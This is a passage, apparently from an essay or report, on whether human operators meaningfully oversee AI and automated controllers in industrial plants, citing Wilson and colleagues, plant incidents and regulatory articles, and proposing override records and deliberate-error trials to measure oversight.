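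The criticism also applies more to some situations in plants than to others. Wilson and colleagues accept that there is a real loop in supervisory control of machinery, where a person monitors a controller and can change its instructions. The operator at Yokkaichi who could stop the AI was therefore really in the loop, at least if that operator could then run the column. A maintenance engineer who had not read the forecast was not, and neither were the operators at Callide once their screens went black.

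Regulators could reasonably reply that their rules already require more than a label. Article 14 lists specific abilities, Article 26 requires authority and training, and the nuclear regulators themselves warn about people who stop monitoring. No single time limit would suit both a pump with thirty days left and a valve with thirty seconds, so regulators could also argue that the rules have to leave the details to each plant. But a rule can require an owner to measure the time available and the time required without setting either, much as the NRC does for fires.

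Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for that effect. A plant's owner could start with a record of how often operators overrode the software and whether they were right. If the record shows no overrides in a year, the software may have been right every time, or the operators may have stopped checking. The owner would need to run a trial with deliberate errors in the software's output to find out which.
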